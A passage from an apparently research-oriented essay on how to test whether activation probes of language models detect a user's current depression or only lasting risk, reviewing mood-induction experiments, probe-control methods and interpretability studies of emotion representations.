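symptom difference = today's symptoms − this person's average symptoms

If a detector's score rises and falls with a person's depression, it probably reflects something that changes with the person's state. If the score hardly changes as the person goes in and out of depression, it probably reflects a lasting characteristic.

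Many studies report a single accuracy figure for all texts from all people, which can hide the difference. Ganesan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *From Word Sequences to Behavioral Sequences*, studied 238 people in the World Trade Center Health Program who recorded video diaries for up to 90 days and rated their symptoms of post-traumatic stress each day. A model predicted the day's symptoms from the transcript. Its correlations with the actual ratings were:

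| Test data | All days pooled | Between people | Within people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later days from the same people | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.30 |
| New people | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.29 |

The pooled 0.66 comes mostly from differences in how severe people's symptoms usually are. The model tracked each person's day-to-day changes much less well, with a correlation of about 0.3 for both familiar and new people. That is still some evidence that it detected a changing state.

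The choice of test data can also reverse a conclusion. In a sample of 20 people, Ganesan and colleagues first assigned days to training and testing at random, and the model had a smaller average error than a rule that always predicted the average (0.52 points against 0.66, on a scale from 1 to 5). On new people, it did worse than the rule (0.76 against 0.62). Overlapping data can similarly make a model seem better at following a person than it is. In a study of mood tracking, *Can We Assess Mental Health through Social Media and Smart Devices?* (2018) describes features that summarise the previous three days, so a test day shares data with neighbouring training days.

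How much people's states appear to change over time depends on the measure. In *A Formative Study of Brief Affective Text* (2026), which followed students' health week by week, lasting differences between the students accounted for 53% to 91% of the variation. The students' short written answers, typically three words long, explained at most another 3.7%. Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from 5,001 posts by 1,667 Reddit users. They attributed about 74% of the variation in the writers' psychological profiles to differences between posts by the same person. But that figure includes measurement error, and their two methods of scoring the same characteristic had an average correlation of only 0.06. They argue that their results are too consistent to be mere noise, but much of the 74% may still be error rather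 than changes in people's states.

Tang, Spilka and colleagues (2025), in *Automated speech and language markers of longitudinal changes in psychosis symptoms*, followed 66 people from admission to a psychiatric hospital until six months after discharge. Trained assessors rated their symptoms at up to four sessions, so the study has good labels for their symptoms at the time. Participants also read a paragraph aloud, named animals, described pictures and talked about themselves. Software extracted 357 features from their speech, which Tang and colleagues combined into one score.

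The score was related to all three groups of symptoms, but the relationship changed over time:

| Symptoms | In hospital | After discharge |
|---|---|---|
| Disordered thinking | Higher scores went with clearly worse symptoms | Little relationship by six months |
| Negative symptoms, such as speaking little | Little relationship | Lower scores went with worse symptoms |
| Positive symptoms, such as hallucinations | Higher scores went with somewhat worse symptoms | The direction reversed |

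This is evidence that speech is related to symptoms present at the time, and some individual features were more consistently related to disordered thinking than the overall score was. But a detector trained on patients in hospital could mislead doctors a few months later, because a rising score might accompany worsening symptoms at admission but improving symptoms after patients return home. Tang and colleagues suggest that acute symptoms, sedation and side effects may hide negative symptoms in hospital.

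The results are also weaker evidence of change within a person than the repeated sessions might suggest. The statistical model allowed each participant a different average level of symptoms, but it did not separate each person's average speech score from that day's difference from it. Its results can therefore mix differences between people with changes within them. Only 22 participants returned at three months and 18 at six. Those who returned had similar symptoms at admission to those who didn't, but they may have recovered differently afterwards. Tang and colleagues did not try to forecast any later outcome, so the study can't show whether the same features would predict a relapse in someone who was well.

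Within-person comparisons do not remove influences that change along with the state. A patient who leaves hospital may have fewer symptoms, a different dose of medication and a quieter place to talk in the same week. The score may also track a precursor of later symptoms. The operator can test for this by checking whether a rise in the score correlates more strongly with symptoms on the same day or a month later.

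### Repeating the comparison among people who deny the state

A detector can pass all these tests by recognising people who know they are depressed, and still miss most of those who have not noticed, as in the earlier example of 120 depressed users. The operator should therefore repeat the crossed design using only people who deny being depressed when asked. Independent evidence, such as an interview about separate symptoms and a partner's description of their behaviour, will show that some of them are depressed and others are not. Since everyone has denied depression, the denial can't explain a difference in scores. The operator should exclude people who told their partner that they were depressed, because they were concealing it from the researchers.

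The operator should also exclude conversations in which the writer states the condition. Someone may tell an interviewer that nothing is wrong after writing "I think I'm depressed again" to the assistant the night before. People who don't know the scores can look for such statements, including indirect ones that mention antidepressants or a therapist. Sentences such as "I don't enjoy anything any more" are harder to classify, because the writer has noticed a symptom but may not connect it with depression. The operator should run the comparison both with and without conversations that contain such sentences. A detector that works only when they are included may be detecting depression that people notice but misname, which could still be useful.

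A diagnosis is a poor choice of outcome for this comparison. People usually receive one only after they or someone close to them has noticed a problem, so a detector could forecast diagnoses among people who are unaware of a problem by picking up signs that they are about to notice it. Interviewing everyone again in August gives an outcome that depends less on who asked for help.

### How many people the study needs

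The smallest cell, users who were well in March and received a diagnosis by August, limits the whole design because it contains only 40 of the original 1,000 users. If the detector flags 20% of them, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points. With 100 people in the cell it would be about 8 points, but finding them would take 2,500 interviews in March. The operator can't save money by interviewing only the people diagnosed by August, because by then it is too late to assess their state in March.

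Studying unaware depression takes many more interviews. If 50 of the 200 depressed users had not noticed their depression, and 10 of those 50 receive a diagnosis, the operator needs about 10,000 interviews to find 100 people who were unaware and then diagnosed. Smaller cells are enough if the difference is large. With 30 people per cell, a gap between 70% and 20% would be clear, but reliably telling 40% from 30% would take about 350 per cell.

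One way to reduce the cost is to give everyone a short questionnaire, then interview everyone whose answers suggest depression and a random tenth of the others. Each person from the random tenth counts as ten in the analysis. This plan works less well for unaware users, because their answers may not suggest depression. Many of them would be in the group where only a tenth are interviewed, and the result could depend heavily on a few people.

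Large datasets can also contain few cases. Kua and colleagues started with 7,226 people, but only 99 people in their test data had many depressive symptoms at age 23, and 26 of those were men. The AUC of 0.737 therefore had a 95% confidence interval from 0.688 to 0.783. When they trained their seven main language models five times with different random settings, one model ranked first in three runs and last in another. An operator who trains each probe only once could mistake such chance variation for a difference between detecting a state and forecasting an outcome.

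## Changing the state by experiment

In the comparisons so far, researchers observe people without changing their state, so depressed users may differ from the others in ways that nobody recorded. An experimenter can avoid this problem by changing the state. Suppose 400 people come to a laboratory, and a coin toss decides whether each watches a sad film clip or a dull one. The two groups will have had about the same number of childhood losses, past depressive episodes and lost jobs. If a detector then scores the sad group's writing higher, lasting risk can't explain the difference.

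### What should move and what should not

A *state reader*, as before, responds to the mood a person is in. A *risk reader* responds to lasting risk. If half of the 400 have recovered from a past depression, the average scores might be:

| Detector | Never depressed, dull clip | Never depressed, sad clip | Recovered, dull clip | Recovered, sad clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State reader | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
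| Risk reader | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Reader of reawakened thoughts | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The bottom row complicates the prediction that only a state reader's output will change. Some people respond to mild sadness with thoughts such as "I'm worthless", which psychologists call cognitive reactivity. In *Altered Gamma-Band Activity as a Potential Biomarker*, 18 people who had recovered from depression showed more of this reactivity after a negative mood induction than 33 controls. Ostovar, Nor and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive Reactivity*, note that reactivity to induced sadness has predicted relapse in recovered patients. A detector of these thoughts responds to a current state, but mostly in people who were already vulnerable. The experimenter therefore has to record past episodes of depression and report results separately for people with and without them.

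Random assignment also doesn't guarantee that the clip changed only mood. The clip gives people something to write about and brings certain words to mind. It also lowers their mood, so a detector that compares earlier messages with later ones could respond to the drop rather than to the low mood itself. Giving the detector only text written after the clip rules out this last possibility.

In *Manipulating emotions for ground truth emotion analysis*, Kleinberg (2020) randomly assigned 517 people to two minutes of a cheerful song from *The Lion King*, the death of the hero's father from the same film, or a documentary about magnets. Average happiness afterwards was 6.1, 2.9 and 4.8 respectively, on a scale from 1 to 9. Everyone then wrote at least 500 characters about how they felt at that moment. Simple lists of positive and negative words distinguished the happy group's texts from the sad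 group's with AUCs of 0.60 to 0.74. The clips must have caused that difference. But the writing task asked participants to describe feelings they had just rated, so the result concerns feelings they had noticed.

### The diary experiment

Onysk and Huys, in *Metareasoning constraints couple narratives, affect and cognition*, come closest to applying this logic to a language model's activations. In their first study, 704 people wrote answers to eight questions about their mood, sleep, energy and so on over the past two weeks. They then filled in standard questionnaires, including the PHQ-9, which asks how often a person has had each of nine symptoms of depression.

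Onysk and Huys ran the answers through the language model Gemma-2-9B, took its activations just after each answer and averaged them into one list, h, per person. They then trained a *supervised sparse autoencoder*, a small network that does two jobs at once:

s = relu((h − b) W)

rebuilt activations = s Wᵀ + b

predicted symptoms = s P + c

Here relu replaces negative numbers with zero, and training adjusts W, P, b and c. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt activations and in the predicted symptoms. It also penalises large values in s, so that only a few entries are active for any one person. For people whose data were not used in training, the predictions correlated with most questionnaire answers at about 0.6 or higher. Because people were asked about the symptoms directly, these predictions are a readout of what they reported.

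The second study had 553 participants and went as follows:

1. Participants filled in the PHQ-9, described their recent mood and energy, recalled as many as they could of 18 mostly emotional words, and rated how happy they were at that moment.
2. They listened to four short diary entries, which Onysk and Huys had edited from answers in the first study. One group heard high-mood entries ("I feel joyful, grateful"), and the other heard low-mood ones. A synthetic voice read both sets in the same flat tone.
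3. They retyped each entry from memory, as if they were actors playing the diarist.
4. They spent three minutes writing a continuation. About half continued in character, and the rest wrote about similar situations in their own lives.
5. They repeated the ratings and the word recall. Finally, they rewrote their earlier accounts of their own mood and energy in a more positive way.

The table gives regression coefficients, with t values (the coefficient divided by its standard error) in brackets. A t value above about 2 or below about -2 is statistically significant.

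| Change in | Low-mood diaries compared with high-mood | Each extra point on the depression readout from the continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness at that moment | −0.10 (−7.28) | −0.03 (−6.60) |
| Positivity of recalled words | −0.11 (−4.68) | −0.02 (−3.76) |
| Feeling "down, depressed, or hopeless" over two weeks | 0.02 (1.98) | 0.01 (3.40) |

The diaries changed how people said they felt, and the readout predicted the size of the change. Onysk and Huys take this as support for their theory that a shared mental state, which limits what a person considers, links stories, mood and memory.

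### What the readout was following

The diaries probably did change people's moods. The drop in rated happiness is large relative to its error, although that analysis includes only about half of the participants. The results did not change after adjusting for how far participants thought they had written what the researchers wanted to hear.

The word recall is less convincing as independent evidence of mood. The list included "joyful" and "happy", which occur in the high-mood diaries, and "tired" and "hopeless", which occur in the low-mood ones. Participants had just heard those words twice and typed out what they remembered, so they may have recalled them better regardless of their mood.

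In the bottom row of the table, half an hour of diaries slightly changed how often people reported feeling hopeless over the previous fortnight, though it can't have changed how often they had actually felt that way. State labels collected with a questionnaire about the past two weeks therefore partly measure mood on the day.

The larger problem is that participants wrote the continuations to match the diaries, and a cheerful person can write a despairing page. The readout differed between the groups by 2.41 points (t = 21), as we would expect if it followed the assigned text. The own-life version is a better test, but the diaries still determined which memories people looked for.

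This also weakens the finding that the readout predicted the size of the mood change, because that analysis pooled the two groups. If the readout showed only which diaries a person had heard, each extra point would still go with a fall in happiness of about 0.04, because the groups differed by 0.10 in happiness and 2.41 in the readout. That is close to the 0.03 that Onysk and Huys found. Judging by the t values, which diaries a person heard also predicted happiness and recall more strongly than the readout did. The readout did better only for the two-week question, which suggests that it contained some information about individuals. Repeating the analysis within each group would show how much.

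Onysk and Huys tested for differences within groups using another measure, the similarity between each continuation and the diaries. People whose continuations were more similar to the high-mood diaries had a larger rise in happiness (p = 0.034). But the experiment didn't assign how closely people imitated the diaries, and someone eager to cooperate might both imitate the diary well and report the expected mood.

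The participants' rewritten accounts of their own mood and energy are closer to what an operator would want to score, because they concern the writer's own life. The readout of these accounts did not differ significantly between the groups (estimated difference 0.15, 95% confidence interval about −0.06 to 0.36, p = 0.152). Everyone had been told to write positively, which could have hidden a difference, and the mood may have faded by then, so this result doesn't show that the readout fails to detect mood. But the experiment also doesn't clearly show that changing someone's mood changes the readout of text whose content the experimenters had not steered.

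A simple addition would separate the effect of mood from that of the assigned text. Half of each diary group could write a gloomy continuation and half a cheerful one. Among people who wrote cheerful continuations, a detector that responds to mood should still give higher scores to those who heard the low-mood diaries.

The study did not test unaware states, because the mood labels were participants' own ratings. At the end, participants said whether the diary tasks had affected their mood, but Onysk and Huys do not report the answers. Even if someone's happiness ratings fell and they denied that the tasks had any effect, they would have noticed being less happy and missed only the cause.

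### Moods that people do not report

To test for unaware states, an experimenter needs to change how people feel without their noticing. The lemon-lime drink experiments described earlier seem to do this, but Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger (2005), in *Unconscious Affective Reactions to Masked Happy Versus Angry Faces Influence Consumption Behavior*, report details that make the result look more fragile. The two studies had 39 and 29 students. In the second, participants who rated the drink first would pay 37 cents for a can after happy faces and 19 cents after angry ones. Those who first rated their mood on 20 adjectives would pay 33 and 34 cents respectively. Either the effect faded within minutes or the questions removed it. In both cases, the people whose valuation changed had not rated their mood straight after the faces.

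*Influence of Suboptimally and Optimally Presented Affective Pictures and Words*, a follow-up by Winkielman and Gogolushko (2018), again found that students drank more after happy faces than after angry ones (p = 0.043), with no significant change in rated mood. They call their conclusion about feelings very tentative, because showing that an effect is absent takes much larger samples. People may also feel something researchers don't ask about. In *Subliminal Affect Valence Words Change Conscious Mood Potency but Not Valence*, hidden pleasant and unpleasant words changed how potent people felt but not how pleasant they felt, so a researcher who asked only about pleasantness would have concluded that they noticed no change in their mood.

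Replication Index's *Unconscious emotions mindless citations of questionable evidence* (2021) is much more sceptical. It examines an influential 1993 experiment in which hidden faces changed how much people liked Chinese characters. The four main comparisons in its first study had t values between 2.23 and 2.59, where significance required more than 2.13. Four narrow successes in a row are suspicious in a study with 16 people per group. Across the wider literature on hidden stimuli, the critique estimates that about 13% of tests should have been significant, but 90% of the published ones were. It does not examine the drink experiments, which build on this work.

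Newer evidence is better, but it concerns failing to see a face rather than failing to notice a mood. Wentura, Rohr and Kiefer (2025), in *Does Affective Processing Require Awareness?*, showed people angry or sad faces for 40 milliseconds and found that these affected how they classified the next face, even when they could hardly tell which emotion they had been shown. When participants in a parallel experiment also rated after every trial how clearly they had seen the first face, the effect disappeared and responses became much slower. Asking about awareness can therefore change the result. The effects are also too brief for someone to write a page while they last.

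### An experiment on an unnoticed low mood

A better test would use something milder than a film about death and longer-lasting than a hidden face, such as quiet, sad background music. Each participant would come twice, a week apart, and hear sad music in one session and neutral music in the other, in random order. Each session would go as follows:

1. The participant sorts shapes on a screen for ten minutes while the music plays.
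2. The participant writes for ten minutes on a neutral topic, such as the route from home to the nearest shop. The music continues, so that the mood doesn't fade.
3. A behavioural task checks whether the mood changed, for instance by measuring how much of a new drink the participant takes, or which emotional words they recall. None of the words should occur in the earlier tasks.
4. The participant answers an open question about whether anything has changed in how they feel, followed by ratings of pleasantness, energy, tension and potency.
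5. Someone who does not know which music was playing runs the detector, with its weights and alarm threshold fixed in advance.

The awareness questions come after the writing because asking them earlier might draw people's attention to the mood or dispel it. A separate group could answer them before writing to show how much the order matters. Human readers should also try to guess the music from each text. If they succeed because people wrote about a "gloomy" street, the topic was not neutral enough.

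The results could then fall into several patterns:

| What differs between the sessions | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Behaviour and score, but not reported mood | The detector responds to a state that people did not report |
| Behaviour, score and reported mood | The detector responds to a state that people noticed |
| Behaviour only | The detector does not pick up this state from this text |
| Score only | The music affected the writing in some other way, or the behavioural task was too crude |

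The pattern in the top row needs careful interpretation, because the people who report no change will include many the music did not affect. Suppose 60 of 100 participants report no change, and the music affected only 20 of those 60. If it raised those 20 people's scores by 0.12, the average rise among the 60 would be 0.04. The researcher should check that behaviour also changed among the 60, and compare each person with their own neutral session. Comparing people who report no change after sad music with different people who report none after neutral music would lose the benefit of random assignment, because the first group may be more resilient.

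The study would need about 400 people in each of two separate groups to have the usual 80% chance of detecting an average shift of a fifth of a standard deviation. Testing everyone twice would reduce this to about 120 people in all, if the two sets of scores correlate at 0.7. But if only a third of those who report no change were affected, the average shift among them would be a third as large, and detecting it would take nine times as many people.

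### Treatment as a manipulation

Successful treatment relieves the state but can leave much of the risk in place. According to *Cognitive reactivity compared to other risk factors*, the risk of relapse is 40–60% after one episode of depression, about 70% after two and 90% after three. *Cognitive Reactivity, Implicit Associations, and the Incidence of Depression* states that negative thoughts tend to return to normal in remission, but the vulnerability may persist undetected until stress or low mood activates it.

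Suppose a clinic randomly assigns 200 depressed people to start treatment now or in eight weeks, and all of them write on a neutral topic at the start and end of those eight weeks. Scores from a detector that reads current depression should fall further in the group treated immediately, while scores from one that counts hints of past episodes should not change in either group. The researcher should compare everyone assigned to each group, including those who did not improve, because people who recover quickly may already have been at lower risk.

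The type of treatment affects how a fall in scores should be interpreted. According to the same paper on implicit associations, cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to question negative thoughts, prevents relapse better than medication does. A fall in scores after therapy could therefore come from a lower risk of relapse as well as better mood. Therapy also gives people new ways to describe their feelings and may make them better at noticing them. Medication avoids most of these effects but can change sleep and energy directly. If scores fall by similar amounts after both treatments in patients whose symptoms improve equally, the most likely explanation is the improvement in symptoms.

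Treatment has a clear advantage over music or film clips because it changes depression itself. Its main weakness for studying states people don't notice is that people who enter a treatment trial usually know that something is wrong.

### Whether brief sadness can stand in for depression

A sad clip can make someone sad, but it doesn't give them symptoms of depression such as two weeks of bad sleep, a lost appetite or no longer enjoying their friends' company. Word use also seems to differ between mild depression and ordinary sadness. *Language Patterns Discriminate Mild Depression From Normal Sadness and Euthymic State* (Smirnova, Cumming and colleagues, 2018) reported this difference after comparing written reports from 124 patients with those of 77 healthy people, 35 of whom were going through normal sadness.

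A detector could therefore pass a sadness experiment and still miss depression in people whose main symptom is loss of interest. It could also fail the experiment but still detect depression well, if it relies on signs of exhaustion or poor concentration that film clips don't produce. A positive result from the music experiment would show that the detector can respond to a mild low mood that people did not report. A researcher would still need to interview people who have depression and deny it to show that the detector can pick up unnoticed depression.

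### Ethical limits

Researchers can't make people clinically depressed, and even mild sadness is riskier for some people than for others. Barnhofer and Chittka (2010), in *Cognitive reactivity mediates the relationship between neuroticism and depression*, used questionnaires to ask how people respond to mild low mood. The return of hopelessness and suicidal thinking during low mood helped to explain current symptoms only in people who had been depressed before. A detector of lasting risk and a detector of present mood would differ most in this group, so testing them would be most informative, but inducing sadness is also most likely to harm them. It would be safer to begin with people who have never been depressed, and to play cheerful music to those who have. This tests the same logic, because a detector of present mood should give lower depression scores when someone's mood improves.

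Unnoticed inductions also make consent harder, because participants who are told to expect sad music will look for sadness. Researchers can say beforehand that some tasks may affect how people feel, without saying which ones or how, and explain everything afterwards. They should also restore participants' mood before they leave. Kleinberg offered all participants the cheerful clip at the end, and the positive rewriting in the diary experiment had the same purpose.

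An operator with millions of users could experiment outside the laboratory by making the assistant's replies slightly gloomier for half of those users. Facebook ran a similar experiment, published in 2014, by changing how many positive and negative words appeared in users' news feeds. Users who saw fewer positive words then wrote fewer themselves. Ferrara and Yang (2015), in *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, object that such experiments have unknown consequences for the people in them. An experiment to test a depression detector would be even harder to justify, because the operator would be lowering the mood of people it suspects are at risk.

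## Testing whether the model itself represents the state

Suppose an operator has run all these comparisons and found that, among people who sincerely deny being depressed and have similar risk factors, the probe gives higher scores to those whom interviewers find depressed. The operator then has a good detector of unnoticed depression. But premise 5 in the argument about the woman in March also assumed that the model itself then represents the depression.

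As Garg's results suggested, a probe's success may come mostly from the text. It may also come from the probe, which could learn to work out who is depressed from activations that do little more than record which words people used. The activations can't contain any information about the woman that the conversation lacks, but they can make that information easier to use. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with an encrypted document, which contains the same information about its topic as an ordinary copy but makes the topic much harder to work out. The operator therefore has to find out how much of the inference from wording to depression the model did, rather than the probe.

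### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes to identify nouns, verbs and other parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict the random tags. ELMo can't have learned these, so they expected a probe to get them right only by memorising which tag went with which word. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's *selectivity*:

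| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units was 0.1 points better than the linear probe on the real tags, but it also memorised nearly all the random tags. Its high accuracy is therefore weak evidence about what ELMo represents. The emotion probes in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* also had a hidden layer, so it would be useful to test them on random labels too.

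This control is informative only when something recurs in the training and test data. For example, if the same people wrote conversations in both, an operator can label each person by coin toss and measure how much a probe gains by recognising the writer. If each user appears only once, no probe can predict the coin tosses for new people, so the control AUC will be about 0.5 for any probe.

Shuffling real labels within groups is more useful here. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffles labels among activations from the same position in a model's written reasoning, which randomises the individual labels but keeps each position's success rate. Probes trained on the real labels beat those trained on shuffled labels by an average AUC of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another. The operator could shuffle diagnoses among the bad sleepers,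 and separately among the good sleepers. In the earlier example, where 60 of 300 bad sleepers and 40 of 700 good sleepers later received a diagnosis, a probe trained on shuffled labels could still reach an AUC of about 0.67 just by recognising bad sleep, so the real probe would have to exceed that figure to show that it detects anything more.

Random labels are an imperfect control, however. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on random tags fell substantially when the probes used a network with random weights, which means this accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random task is unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control it always has the same tag, so the best solution is a lookup table. Selectivity is a good reason to prefer a small probe, but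 it doesn't measure how much information the model represents.

### Word counts, conditional probing and untrained networks

The operator should also train a classifier on the text alone. A common choice of input is TF-IDF, which counts words but gives less weight to those that occur in most texts. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) treats a probe as evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it beats the best text-only baseline.

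Probes beat word counts by widely varying margins. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), probes for flattering or overly agreeable replies were ahead by only 0.01 to 0.08 AUC. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), which tested whether a text was positive or negative, activations scored 0.97 and word counts 0.83, because word counts handle phrases like "not bad" poorly. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports a clear advantage for probes on datasets that neither method had trained on. *Structured but Silent* (2026) ran a harder test, using 220 queries whose wording suggested the wrong answer about which abilities they required. The probes were right 79% of the time, and three text-based methods were right about 62% of the time.

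For depression, the operator could collect cheerful messages from depressed people and gloomy ones from people who are well. If the probe still beats word counts on these messages, the model has combined the clues in some way that counting cannot. But the result may represent something other than depression, such as the writer's isolation or trouble with the project.

A weak baseline can make the model's contribution look larger than it is. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* reports that emotion probes were right about 14% of the time before the network's first layer, which is chance for seven categories, and 64% to 74% of the time a quarter of the way through. But those probes read only the last token, which contains almost nothing about the message before the first layer. The rise shows that the network moved information to that token, not that the emotion was hard to identify from the words.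 *Represented but misread* (2026) uses a fairer comparison for a different task, averaging the model's initial embeddings of all the tokens. The comparison also includes sequences of characters and words, and 14 surface features such as text length.

Subtracting one accuracy from another can also hide a real contribution, because the words and the activations may be useful for different people. Hewitt and colleagues' conditional probing deals with this by training one probe on the baseline alone and another on the baseline together with the activations:

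contribution of the activations = performance(baseline + activations) − performance(baseline)

Suppose word counts reach an AUC of 0.74, activations 0.75, and the two together 0.80. A simple comparison measures the activations' advantage over word counts, which is 0.01. Conditional probing measures what the activations add to word counts, which is 0.06. The operator can also include the recorded risk factors in the baseline. When Hewitt and colleagues tested conditional probing on the model RoBERTa, ordinary comparisons suggested that information about parts of speech faded in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the part already available from the words themselves had faded.

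The last control is a network with the same design but random weights. This network still mixes the tokens together, so a probe can often use its activations to recover which words a message contained. If the probe scores 0.76 on the untrained network and 0.78 on the trained one, training has contributed very little to the probe's performance.

### Information, use and possible error

A probe that passes these controls shows that the activations contain information about depression in a usable form. The model may still make no use of it. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, therefore adds two further criteria, which she takes from the philosophy of cognitive science, and gives a test for each:

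1. **Information.** A probe can predict the property from the activations.
2. **Use.** The model uses that information to perform a task. The researcher changes the activations so that probes become less certain about the property, while probes for other properties give the same answers as before. If the model used the information, its output should get worse.
3. **Misrepresentation.** The activations can be wrong about the property in a particular case. The researcher moves them towards the truth, again leaving other properties alone, and the output should improve.

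Harding's example is a model that wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. One explanation is that its activations mark "waltzes" as a verb. If so, changing the activations to mark it as a noun should make the model more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical.

The criteria apply only relative to a task, so the operator has to choose one where depression makes a difference. Predicting what the user will write next is a natural choice.

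| Criterion | "The user is depressed now" | "The user will become depressed" |
|---|---|---|
| Information | A probe predicts the results of the March interviews | A probe predicts who becomes depressed by August among people who were well in March |
| Use | Removing the information makes the model worse at predicting this week's messages, while probes for later depression stay the same | Removing it makes the model worse at predicting messages months later, while probes for present depression stay the same |
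| Misrepresentation | The reading is high for someone who is well, and lowering it improves predictions of their next messages | The readings are too high for some group of people, and lowering them improves predictions of that group's later messages |

The claim that a person is depressed now and the claim that they will become depressed differ most in what would make them wrong. If someone is well in March and becomes depressed in July, activations that represented them in March as already depressed were wrong at the time, but activations that represented them as about to become depressed were right. If the activations represented a 30% risk, one person staying well wouldn't make them wrong, because seven out of ten such people should stay well, so an error in the risk can be detected only across many people.

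The condition that other properties stay the same is the hardest to meet. Nobody can check every property, so the operator has to choose which to check. Here the list should include sleep, bereavement, tiredness and tone as well as later depression. Present and later depression are also correlated, and there may be no edit that changes one without the other. Harding accepts that in some such cases it may be indeterminate which of the two the activations represent. The operator could then say that the model represents something related to depression, but not that it represents the user as depressed *now*.

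Philosophers disagree about parts of this scheme. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the misrepresentation criterion and argues that tying representation to one task makes explanations less general. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) also considers the criterion redundant for its purposes, but requires coherence and uniformity as well as accuracy and use. Coherence would be a useful check here, since a high reading for "depressed now" should go with a low one for "well now". But dropping the misrepresentation test removes the clearest way to tell a present state from a risk.

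### The emotion study of Claude Sonnet 4.5

The most detailed evidence about emotion in a large deployed model comes from Anthropic. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, examined Claude Sonnet 4.5 as follows:

1. They listed 171 emotion words and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each, in which a character felt that emotion.
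2. They averaged the model's activations over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average across all emotions. This left one direction in the activations for each emotion.
3. To reduce the influence of other features, they removed the main directions along which activations varied in emotionally neutral text.
4. They measured how strongly the activations pointed in each direction while the model processed other text.

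The resulting readings respond to meaning as well as to individual words. In one test, a user says they feel great after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more. Changing the dose from 1,000 milligrams to a life-threatening 8,000 raised the "terrified" reading in the later layers, even on the user's own words. It would be a mistake to take this reading as the user's emotion, because the user feels great. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret it as the model's assessment of the situation, which here includes a danger the user has not noticed.

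They also tested whether readings near the end of a message reflected the user's emotion or the reply to come. They wrote eight messages in which the two should differ, such as one from someone dismissed without warning after fifteen years. They took readings at the punctuation near the end of the user's message and at the colon just before the reply. The two sets of readings were only weakly correlated (r = 0.11). The reading for "loving" rose at the colon in all eight cases, whatever emotion the user had expressed.

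The researchers then let the model write the first 20 tokens of each reply. Readings at the colon predicted the emotion readings in the reply with a correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for readings at the end of the user's message. So a signal that looks like the user's state may instead reflect text the model is about to write.

The figure of 0.11 comes from eight messages chosen to separate user and reply, so the correlation in ordinary conversations could be much higher. A higher correlation would make the problem worse for an operator. If a sad message usually leads to a sympathetic reply, a probe placed just before the reply can appear to detect the user's sadness when it mostly measures the coming sympathy. The woman's probe might give her a high score because the assistant is about to respond with concern.

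The same problem affects the finding in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* that a user's emotion stays readable for hundreds of tokens into the reply. Anger and fear lasted longest, while joy and surprise faded quickly. The model can still attend to the user's message, but it is also processing its own reply, and a long, soothing reply suggests that the user was upset. Researchers could separate these two sources by pairing different messages with the same fixed reply. The labels also limit the finding, because a language model assigned them to Reddit posts, some of which it had rewritten to add emotion. One example labelled as sadness reads "they're all so beautiful!!!! you're amazing!!" Nobody measured how the writers felt, so at best the probe tracked how emotional a post sounded.

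### Emotions that a character does not express

Sofroniew and colleagues found that their emotion readings were mostly local: they followed whichever emotion mattered for the current phrase. They then looked for a signal that tracks what a speaker feels throughout a conversation, even when that emotion isn't relevant to the current phrase. Such a signal is closer to what a detector of unnoticed states would need. They generated dialogues in which a preamble described a character's emotion, and trained one probe to choose among 15 emotions using the activations on that character's turns. Random guessing would be right 6.7% of the time.

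| Scripted situation | Accuracy on held-out dialogues |
|---|---|
| The character expresses the emotion naturally | 71.3% |
| The character hides it | 76.0% |
| Unexpressed, while talking about a neutral topic | 38.6% |
| Unexpressed, while writing a story | 76.0% |
| Unexpressed, while discussing other people | 82.6% |

Despite these strong figures, the probe may not show that the model keeps track of unexpressed emotions. When the researchers ran it on a large collection of natural documents, the readings were very low, and the passages with the highest readings contained little discernible emotion. The researchers suspect that the probe had learned quirks of the generated dialogues. Oddly, the probe also did better on hidden emotions than on openly expressed ones, which would make sense if the scripts for hiding an emotion had a recognisable style.

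The characters' emotions came from a script, so the labels record what a writer was told to portray. None of the five situations includes a person who has an emotion without noticing it. Accuracy was lowest for the neutral topic, the situation most like the woman's conversation about a late project.

The model may still keep track of people's emotions despite this failure. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that it may store the information in a nonlinear form, or leave it spread over earlier tokens and retrieve it when needed. Their evidence for retrieval comes from 16 passages in which two people felt different emotions. When the text mentioned one of them again, the reading for that person's emotion rose in the later layers, while the reading for the other person's stayed low. In theory, optimal prediction requires only that the information be available when it helps, so a probe of a single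 token can easily miss it.

In dialogues, the model represented the current speaker's emotion and the other speaker's emotion along separate, nearly unrelated directions. These directions did not depend on which speaker was the human or the AI, and labeling the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2" gave similar results. The direction for the other speaker also seemed to include how the current speaker might react. A probe trained on the user's turns may therefore measure something quite different on the assistant's turns.

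### Extracting a model's beliefs about its user

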